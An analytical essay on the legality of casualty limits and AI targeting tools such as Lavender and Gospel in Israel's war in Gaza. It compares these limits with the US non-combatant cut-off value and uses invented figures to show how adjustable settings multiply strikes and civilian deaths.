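Uncertainty about the target makes a strike harder to justify. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these tools into three stages: deciding who legally counts as a target, classifying people, and identifying and locating the individual. A mistake at any stage can remove the strike's whole military advantage. In the earlier invented example, only 72 of 100 strikes could kill a militant, because some names were wrong and some men had moved on. If 15 other people were in each house, whether or not the man was there, the 100 strikes would kill about 1,500 civilians, or roughly 21 for each militant.

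Even if 15 deaths were not excessive, Article 57 would require the officer to look for a way to cause fewer. He might wait until part of the family had gone out, attack the man elsewhere or use a smaller bomb. The officers said that the army used unguided bombs on such men to save expensive ones. Armies may consider their stocks when they decide what is feasible, and Israel had reason to fear a second war in Lebanon. But a shortage of guided bombs does not make it necessary to attack the man that night, and waiting would have used no extra munitions.

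### The American cut-off value

The United States used a similar number, called the non-combatant cut-off value, in its war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. A commander who expected a strike to kill more civilians than this number had to seek approval from a higher level. Abraham quotes figures that General Peter Gersten, deputy commander for operations and intelligence in that war, gave to an American defence magazine in 2021. For a low-level commander the value was "typically zero", and Gersten said that "we ran zero for the longest time". A strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from normal procedure, and he needed special permission for it from General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command. For Osama bin Laden the value would have been 30.

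This 30 was a standing value, whereas the 300 deaths that a source says the Israeli army authorised to kill Ayman Nofal applied to a single strike, though people often compare the two. The American zero and the Israeli 20 are more comparable, because both applied to low-ranking men and both set the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer had to ask for approval. The table applies these two limits to the house with 15 civilians.

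| Kind of number | What happens at an estimate of 15 | Who weighs harm against advantage |
|---|---|---|
| American value of zero, as Gersten describes it | The request goes up to the head of Central Command | The general, if he considers the strike properly |
| Threshold of 20 for a mid-ranking officer, on the Israeli military's account of how thresholds work | The officer may decide for himself | The mid-ranking officer |
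| Limit of 20, as A. describes it | The officer approves | Nobody |

A casualty limit can require higher approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. This adds a check on dangerous strikes, and officers still have a legal duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in all the others. A limit that automatically permits strikes below it removes that duty for those strikes. The first kind of limit can become the second, with no change in the number, if officers stop thinking about the strikes they are allowed to approve. This could happen in an American headquarters too. A limit of zero reduces the damage because, even if officers treat it as automatic permission, it covers only strikes they expect to kill no civilians.

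The war against Islamic State was also easier in some ways for the attacking army, because American cities were not under rocket fire and local troops did most of the fighting on the ground. A low casualty limit did not guarantee few deaths. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians because officers did not know that families were sheltering in the building.

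The Pentagon's later handling of the number is harder to follow than what has happened to the safeguards around it. In 2022 Austin, by then Secretary of Defense, signed an action plan to reduce civilian harm, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes as building on work under three predecessors. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that training in avoiding civilian harm had been "negligible" in many American commands.

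By 2026 the effort was breaking down. An article on Lawfare, a national security law site, describes the Trump administration's disdain for the plan, but says the breakdown began earlier and that campaigns from Gaza to Lebanon seem to have changed ideas of how much civilian harm is acceptable. A statement on Just Security objects to remarks in September 2025 and March 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed rules of engagement. Gersten's figures therefore describe American practice in one war and are a poor guide to what American officers may do now.

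### The claim that military lawyers approved the limits

A. told Abraham that the army's international law department had never before given "sweeping approval" for a limit that high. He considered killing Hamas soldiers clearly lawful, but he objected that officers were directly told they could kill many civilians along with them. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist", he said.

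This claim comes from one source, who served in a target operation room, not in the legal department. He may have seen the department's advice or only heard superiors refer to it. His wording is also consistent with the army's explanation. He said that officers could kill 20 civilians alongside a junior operative "even without special permission", which is how someone would describe a threshold for approval. The lawyers may have approved a rule about who decides, and officers may have understood it as a rule about what was allowed. Abraham's sources said the fixed numbers saved time, but a threshold for approval would also save time by sparing officers a call to their superiors.

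If the lawyers did advise that any strike on a junior operative was lawful if it killed no more than 20 civilians, their advice was wrong for the reasons above. The advice might still help an officer who relied on it in good faith, because it bears on what he knew and intended, but it would not make an excessive attack lawful. Ben Saul, a law professor and United Nations special rapporteur, pointed out in +972 Magazine that Israel has military lawyers, a military justice system and rules meant to secure compliance, but he doubted they were working in this war.

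### The argument that the configuration itself is unlawful

Rehak and Woodcock argue in *Automating civilian harm*, their June 2026 paper on Lavender, that its use led to systematic violations of the law. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Woodcock says that reportedly spending seconds on each name clearly failed to meet the duty to verify targets. Rehak says the rating cut-off was lowered when aircraft were available and targets had run out, which in his view means that the calculated targets never had a factual basis that could justify attacking them.

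Woodcock's point is strong for the cases it covers. The army had photographs, other intelligence and, for men asleep at home, usually more time, so a check that could only remove women fell short of everything feasible. Rehak's point goes too far, because lowering the cut-off does not erase the evidence against the men already above it, some of whom were certainly fighters. But if B. is right, lowering it does show that the army set how sure it had to be about the men it added according to its supply of aircraft, and no reading of the duty to verify allows that.

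*Bericht* (2026), a report by the German data protection association Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, summarises a May 2026 talk in which Rehak went further. He said the system stores accepted numbers of civilian deaths for junior and senior targets, and that these settings, together with the adjustable cut-off, already amount to a mass violation of the law of war. He also said a lower score allows fewer civilian deaths, but none of the officers has described that, and A. and B. both speak of a single number for all junior operatives.

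Rehak's conclusion is open to the objection that the proportionality rule prohibits disproportionate attacks, and setting a casualty limit is not itself an attack. The same setting would be lawful if officers still weighed every strike. His argument holds if the setting replaced that judgment, as some officers say it did. In that case, the people who chose the number were in effect deciding on thousands of attacks at once, and the duties in Article 57 applied to them as well as to the officer at the screen.

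The law gives commanders some discretion, as long as they act reasonably. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn that if armies get used to striking very fast and on a large scale, ideas of what counts as reasonable or "excessive" may gradually shift to match. A standing limit could have the same effect without any software, since an officer who has approved fifty strikes with estimates near 20 civilian deaths will probably find the next one ordinary.

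### Courts and United Nations inquiries

The best-known international decisions on the war are not based on the casualty limits. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants, which are not verdicts, for Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The court's public summary dealt mainly with the denial of food, water, medicine and fuel. The judges found enough material on only two incidents of attacks against civilians. In South Africa's genocide case, the International Court of Justice ordered Israel in 2024 to take protective measures, but it did not rule on particular strikes in those orders.

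The UN human rights office came closer to the subject in a June 2024 study of six Israeli attacks, including the one on Shuja'iya that B. described. Based mainly on the destruction, the likely weapons and the verified deaths, the study concluded that the army may have repeatedly violated fundamental principles of the law of war. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which is a different legal question.

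*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites a statement of 15 April 2024 in which UN experts deplored the "purported" use of AI to destroy homes in Gaza. These experts are independent, and their statements are not legally binding. *Arming International Crimes*, a 2026 report by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that opposes German arms exports to Israel, says that UN bodies and international courts have documented extensive patterns of unlawful attacks. Those findings concern the attacks and are not rulings on the orders behind them.

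A criminal court would probably have to assess the limits by examining individual strikes. The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage, which is a higher bar than the rule in the protocol. Prosecutors usually struggle to prove what a commander expected, but here the army reportedly recorded the casualty estimate in the target file. For a strike on a junior operative with an estimate of 15 civilian casualties, the remaining questions would be what military advantage the officer expected and whether he had considered that advantage at all.

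## What the case shows about limits that commanders can change

By the officers' accounts, whether the army could bomb a junior operative's house depended on four settings that people in the army could change: who counted as an operative, the rating cut-off, the list of men whom software tracked to their homes, and the casualty limit. Even if the file on a house showed that officers expected 15 civilians to die there, it would not explain why the army could bomb the house that night but not a month earlier.

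### Who could change each setting

| Setting | Who reportedly changed it | How fast | Who else had to agree | Direction under pressure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted as an operative | "The army", when it made every rank a target; nobody says who made later changes | Soon after 7 October | Nobody mentioned | Wider | Several officers on the ranks; B. alone on the later changes |
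| Rating cut-off | Officers ("we", in B.'s words) | The same day | Nobody mentioned | Down | A colonel's 2023 lecture shows that it could change; B. alone says why it did |
| Tracking list | A fairly junior officer | In one day | Nobody | Longer | The officer himself |
| Casualty limit | Military high command | About seven hours after the attack began | A. says that army lawyers approved it | Up; later down, up and down again | Officers who knew the order; B. alone on the first fall |

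The last row is the best supported, because the military acknowledges that it used thresholds and adjusted its regulations. The lowered cut-off, the additions to the tracker and the first fall in the casualty limit each rest on one anonymous man's account, and the military denies that Lavender predicts who is a militant. The film "Naza" adds little support for these claims. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the film's 24 witnesses talk about different subjects, from software to soldiers burning homes, so no single claim is confirmed by all 24.

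The casualty limit seems to have had the most oversight. Nobody has described a second person approving changes to the other settings. Abraham's sources may not have known what their superiors approved, but the man who added about 1,200 names to the tracker said he made that decision alone.

The casualty limit is also the only setting that anyone clearly remembers commanders tightening. Outside pressure may explain this. Foreign governments could see the death toll and complain about it, and Abraham's sources credit American pressure with some of the later restraint. But hardly anyone outside the army knew about Lavender until April 2024, so few people could demand that the army raise its cut-off.

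There was pressure inside the army for more strikes. One of Abraham's sources said that more names went into the tracker whenever the pace of killing slowed, and B. said that officers lowered the cut-off on days without targets. In both cases, officers responded to a fall in strikes by adding names, which produced more alerts and raised the number of strikes again. A commander who tightens the casualty limit also reduces strikes, and lower-ranking officers were used to making up for that kind of fall.

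In an invented example, a limit of 20 civilians per strike lets officers bomb 90 percent of the homes on a list of 10,000 names, or 9,000 homes. If commanders cut the limit to five and only 40 percent of the homes still qualify, the number falls to 4,000. To get back to 9,000, officers would need a list of 22,500 names, and the extra 12,500 would be people further down the ranking, who are less likely to be militants. Each strike would endanger fewer people, but more of the people targeted would be civilians. No source says that officers responded to a lower limit this way, though they had the means to do so and, on B.'s account, were under pressure.

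Each added name also brought a family under closer surveillance. According to WBOI's review of "Naza", the tracker used what children said to confirm that their fathers were at home. In another soldier's account, described by GreatReporter, a father had gone out and left his phone behind, and the bomb killed his two young daughters. An officer who adds 1,200 names in a day cannot know how many such cases will follow.

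The army probably never had a single value for each setting. RUSI notes that Israeli procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders in Gaza. If so, B. may have had a limit of five while A. still had 20.

### How the changes multiply

The cut-off and the casualty limit are enough to show the effect, again with invented figures. A strict cut-off marks 10,000 people and a loose one marks 30,000. A limit of five civilians allows strikes on 40 percent of the marked people's homes, and a limit of 20 allows strikes on 90 percent.

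| | Limit of 5 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off: 10,000 people | 4,000 strikes | 9,000 strikes |
| Loose cut-off: 30,000 people | 12,000 strikes | 27,000 strikes |

Lowering the cut-off triples the number of strikes, and raising the casualty limit multiplies it by 2.25, so the two changes together multiply it by 6.75. Nobody in the example has disobeyed an order, and no strike exceeds the limit in force that day, although many may still break the law on proportionality. Whoever made each change saw its separate effect but did not have to consider the combined increase.

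Deaths grow faster than strikes because a higher limit allows strikes on homes with more people in them. If the average estimate is three civilians under the lower limit and eight under the higher one, expected deaths rise from 12,000 to 216,000, 18 times as many. Mistaken identifications also grow faster than strikes. If 5 percent of the names on the strict list are wrong and 20 percent of those on the loose one, officers would be allowed to bomb the homes of 200 wrongly marked people under the strict settings and 5,400 under the loose ones.

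The number of strikes also depends on how many people officers put on the tracking list. If they had tracked half of the strict list and later everyone on the loose one, strikes would have risen from 2,000 to 27,000, or 13.5 times as many.

The army carried out far fewer than 27,000 strikes on the homes of junior operatives. In the first two months it attacked roughly 25,000 targets of all kinds, including tunnels, launchers and high-rises, according to Responsible Statecraft. Many listed men had fled or never went home, and the air force had a limited number of aircraft and bombs. When the settings are loose enough, the number of deaths depends on constraints like these. This fits E.'s explanation that the mass strikes stopped mainly because the army was saving munitions.

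The example also assumes that officers approve every strike with an estimate within the limit. The military denies this and says an officer can refuse such a strike. If officers refused half of the strikes with estimates between six and 20, 65 percent of the homes would pass instead of 90 percent. The loose settings would still produce 19,500 strikes, almost five times the original number. Even if officers refused all the strikes in that range, the longer list alone would triple the original number.

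A daily cap on total deaths stays the same even if commanders lower the cut-off or raise the limit per strike. The army briefly had such a cap in October 2023, when it allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. At 500 expected deaths a day, the strikes allowed by the strict settings would take at least 24 days. Those allowed by the loose settings would take at least 432, which would give people more than a year to object. But commanders can change a cap as easily as the other settings, and the army dropped its own after two days.

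### When a number did restrain officers

The strongest evidence that a casualty limit can hold an army back is an officer's complaint about one. B. said that when the limit fell to five civilians, it "made it really difficult for us to attack", because his unit could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. He had no obvious reason to invent this obstacle to work that his superiors wanted done faster, and he would hardly have noticed the change if the limit had been a formality.

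The evidence is limited because only B. recalls the limit falling to five, and he doesn't say how many strikes this prevented. By his account, the earlier limit of 15 hardly restrained anyone, so the limit restrained his unit only when it was low enough to rule out strikes expected to kill an ordinary family at home and officers were comparing it with an estimate of civilian casualties. It no longer restrained them after commanders raised it again.

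A reported exchange in the Israeli cabinet suggests that the need for approved targets could also slow the bombing. Ben Daniel, citing the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, writes that Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers some 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to bring down buildings.

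The story is second-hand, and Netanyahu may have been venting. If it is accurate, the head of the army gave the prime minister a procedural reason for not bombing more. The limit of 20 had been in force for two days by then, so the army had wide permission to endanger civilians but was short of targets. According to the NZ Herald's copy of the Washington Post investigation, the target bank then ran low and the army turned to the Gospel, which could quickly generate hundreds more targets.

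### Whether software or policy was the cause

The 2024 +972 Magazine essay *Why human agency is still central* attributes the deaths to human decisions. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the magazine that the technology is a problem but that how armies use it comes down to "human decisions". The order of events supports him, because the high command raised the casualty limit on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists.

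That order also made home tracking much deadlier. According to the *New York Times* inquiry, quoted in Political Wire, the military could now attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, "instead of only when they were alone outside". Before the war, an alert that a junior operative had just joined his family would normally have been a reason to wait.

The pace of the bombing also supports this view. By the army's figures, the air force struck about 537 targets a day in the first five days and about 410 a day over the next 30, so the fastest bombing came before officers could act on Lavender's lists automatically.

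In earlier wars, the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after ten days or three weeks, but in 2023 it was still striking hundreds a day after a month. Two people told the Post that refilling the target bank with AI let the campaign continue uninterrupted. The tools' main effect may have been to prolong the bombing, which is easy to miss when people discuss only their speed.

Ben Daniel argues that the number of strikes changed what the limits meant. Officers could approve each strike individually while the strikes together killed on an enormous scale, and the laws of war apply to each attack separately. Arithmetic supports his argument. If the army applies a limit of 20 to a list of 50 senior commanders, expected civilian deaths cannot exceed 1,000, but if the list contains tens of thousands of homes, the limit in practice no longer restrains the total.

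This problem would remain even if every name on Lavender's list had been correct, because the total would still have grown with the list. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers how such tools expand the scale and speed at which an army can generate *lawful* targets. But *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), an article on GreatReporter, points out that producing more recommendations does not establish that an army may lawfully attack more people or buildings.

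Ben Daniel goes further and says that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, which is harder to accept. By his own account, Netanyahu wanted the air force to bomb buildings whether or not anyone had approved them as targets, and an air force can do that without AI. About half the targets in the first five days were high-rises and public buildings. But without the tools, the army would have lacked an approved target for each strike. Ben Daniel's argument is stronger when he makes this point, writing that the killing could not have received legal sanction in the army's strike rooms without them.

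He also cites a precedent, writing that unintended deaths grew as Israeli bombs became more accurate because precision became an argument for using more force. This explanation is plausible, but the trend alone doesn't prove it, because Israel's wars in Gaza also changed in length and aim.

Defenders of the army use almost the same counterfactual. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, calls the automation a "mechanical necessity" because Hamas was holding more than 240 hostages, allies were pressing Israel to finish quickly, and analysts could not find tens of thousands of targets by hand within weeks. Without Lavender, she argues, Israel would have had to flatten whole areas with less precise weapons. She does not consider attacking fewer people. She and Ben Daniel disagree about almost everything else, but both say that software let the army attack listed individuals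 faster than it could have by hand.

Her argument also covers only the search for targets. Software may well be necessary to pick 37,000 names out of 2.3 million people, but that doesn't mean officers had to approve them in seconds. The army's target centre probably had enough staff to spend several minutes on each. Allies' impatience also cannot explain the casualty limit, because the high command set it within hours of the Hamas attack.

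Israel National News' *A poisoned lens, a predetermined verdict, and questionable evidence made to fit* offers a better defence of the limit itself. It argues that before 7 October a commander might have spared a Hamas operative because civilians were nearby, but afterwards he could reasonably ask whether Israelis would die if he did. Nobody can photograph or count the people a strike saved, while the dead in Gaza are visible. The article concludes that a looser policy does not prove that Israel stopped caring about civilians.

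That is fair, but the argument doesn't justify any particular limit. Since nobody can count the attacks that a strike prevented, the same reasoning could support a limit of 20, 50 or 200. The army also lacked information that it could have collected. Officers heard at once when there were too few targets, but they say the army had dropped the checks that would have shown how many civilians died in a junior operative's house.

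RUSI takes a position between these views, arguing that the army used the tools to expand and speed up its targeting instead of refining it. It blames failures of accuracy "solely" on human choices. It says a good system with a high threshold for identifying people would reduce mistaken strikes, while a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. RUSI acknowledges that it relies on the same contested reporting as everyone else, but its point about thresholds would hold for any system that scores people.

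People also disagree about whether the limits created the demand for software or the software encouraged the higher limits. Suchman, writing for the AI Now Institute in early 2024, says the loosened rules created a need for "an unbroken stream of candidate targets", which the Gospel existed to supply. In the Washington Post report, as Slashdot reproduces it, some people familiar with the army's practices argue that automation enabled the higher casualty limits by making targets easy to generate.

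Suchman's order of events fits the first days, because the limit rose before officers had the long lists. The reverse order may fit the later rise that B. recalls, which probably came around the time the army approved those lists. A commander with thousands of names and a limit of five has a new reason to raise the limit. Nobody has reported what the commanders were thinking, so this explanation is a guess.

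The invented table can't be used to divide the blame by numbers, because 10,000 of the 23,000 added strikes required both changes. Responsibility is easier to assign, because people chose both settings. Although the cut-off was part of the software, lowering it was a decision about whom to kill, which officers made, by B.'s account, because they had run out of targets.

### What follows for a limit in software

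The officers describe people comparing a casualty estimate with a limit. Nobody has shown that any program in Gaza blocked strikes whose estimates exceeded the limit. Engineers could easily build such a program, but commanders reportedly changed the limits, so it would restrict strikes only to whatever limit they set.

Suppose a targeting program blocks any strike whose estimated civilian casualties exceed a stored limit. With the limit set at five, it blocks a strike on a house with 12 civilians inside. If a commander raises the limit to 20, the program allows the same strike, and it has worked correctly both times. Such a program protects the people in the house from a tired or vengeful officer who would have ignored his orders, but not from whoever sets the limit. In Gaza, the reported loosening of the casualty limit came from the high command.

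Its protection also depends on the estimate, because a faulty phone reading that lowers the estimate has the same effect as a higher limit.

The person who sets the parameters within which an algorithm can allow civilian deaths takes on more responsibility than anyone else in the process, because a single change can affect thousands of strikes. A man quoted in the London Review of Books calls setting them "the ultimate abdication of responsibility", and it may feel that way to someone far from the bombing. The junior officer who lengthened the tracking list also took on some of this responsibility, but recognised it only later.

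An army could make the settings harder to change. The order of 7 October had an obvious justification while gunmen were still inside Israel, but the limit of 20 stayed in force for 29 days. If the order had lapsed after 72 hours, the high command would have had to renew it on 10 October and could have been asked for a new reason. Commanders might well have renewed it in the mood officers describe, but there would at least be a record of who did so and why.

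The cut-off could have a similar safeguard. Before officers acted on a lower cut-off, analysts would check a sample of the names it added. The army had already checked several hundred names once. At an hour per name, 100 analysts could check 300 in three hours, so even an army in a hurry would have time to do it.

Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person can refuse. A. says that the army's lawyers approved the limit of 20, so legal approval did not keep it low. RUSI suggests that under the pressure of so many strikes, legal advice on each one might be reduced to checking whether the predicted deaths were at an acceptable rate. A lawyer doing that would apply the limit without questioning it.

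Checks after the strikes are necessary too, because without them nobody can tell whether a setting was too loose. RUSI warns that a model that gets no feedback repeats its errors and may become less accurate as conditions change. Ben Daniel claims that the army records everyone whom the algorithm marked and a strike killed as a terrorist, which would hide the algorithm's mistakes, according to the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's summary of his article, *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*. The army's intelligence database casts some doubt on this, because it listed only about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, so at least one part of the army kept a stricter count. According to the same summary, the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, and no senior officer had gone on trial.

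All these rules would bind junior officers better than the high command, which can repeal them by order. Only institutions that do not answer to the high command can restrain it, such as courts, a parliament or an ally that supplies the bombs. American pressure reportedly helped to end the mass strikes on junior operatives, but not the approvals of high civilian casualties in strikes on senior commanders.
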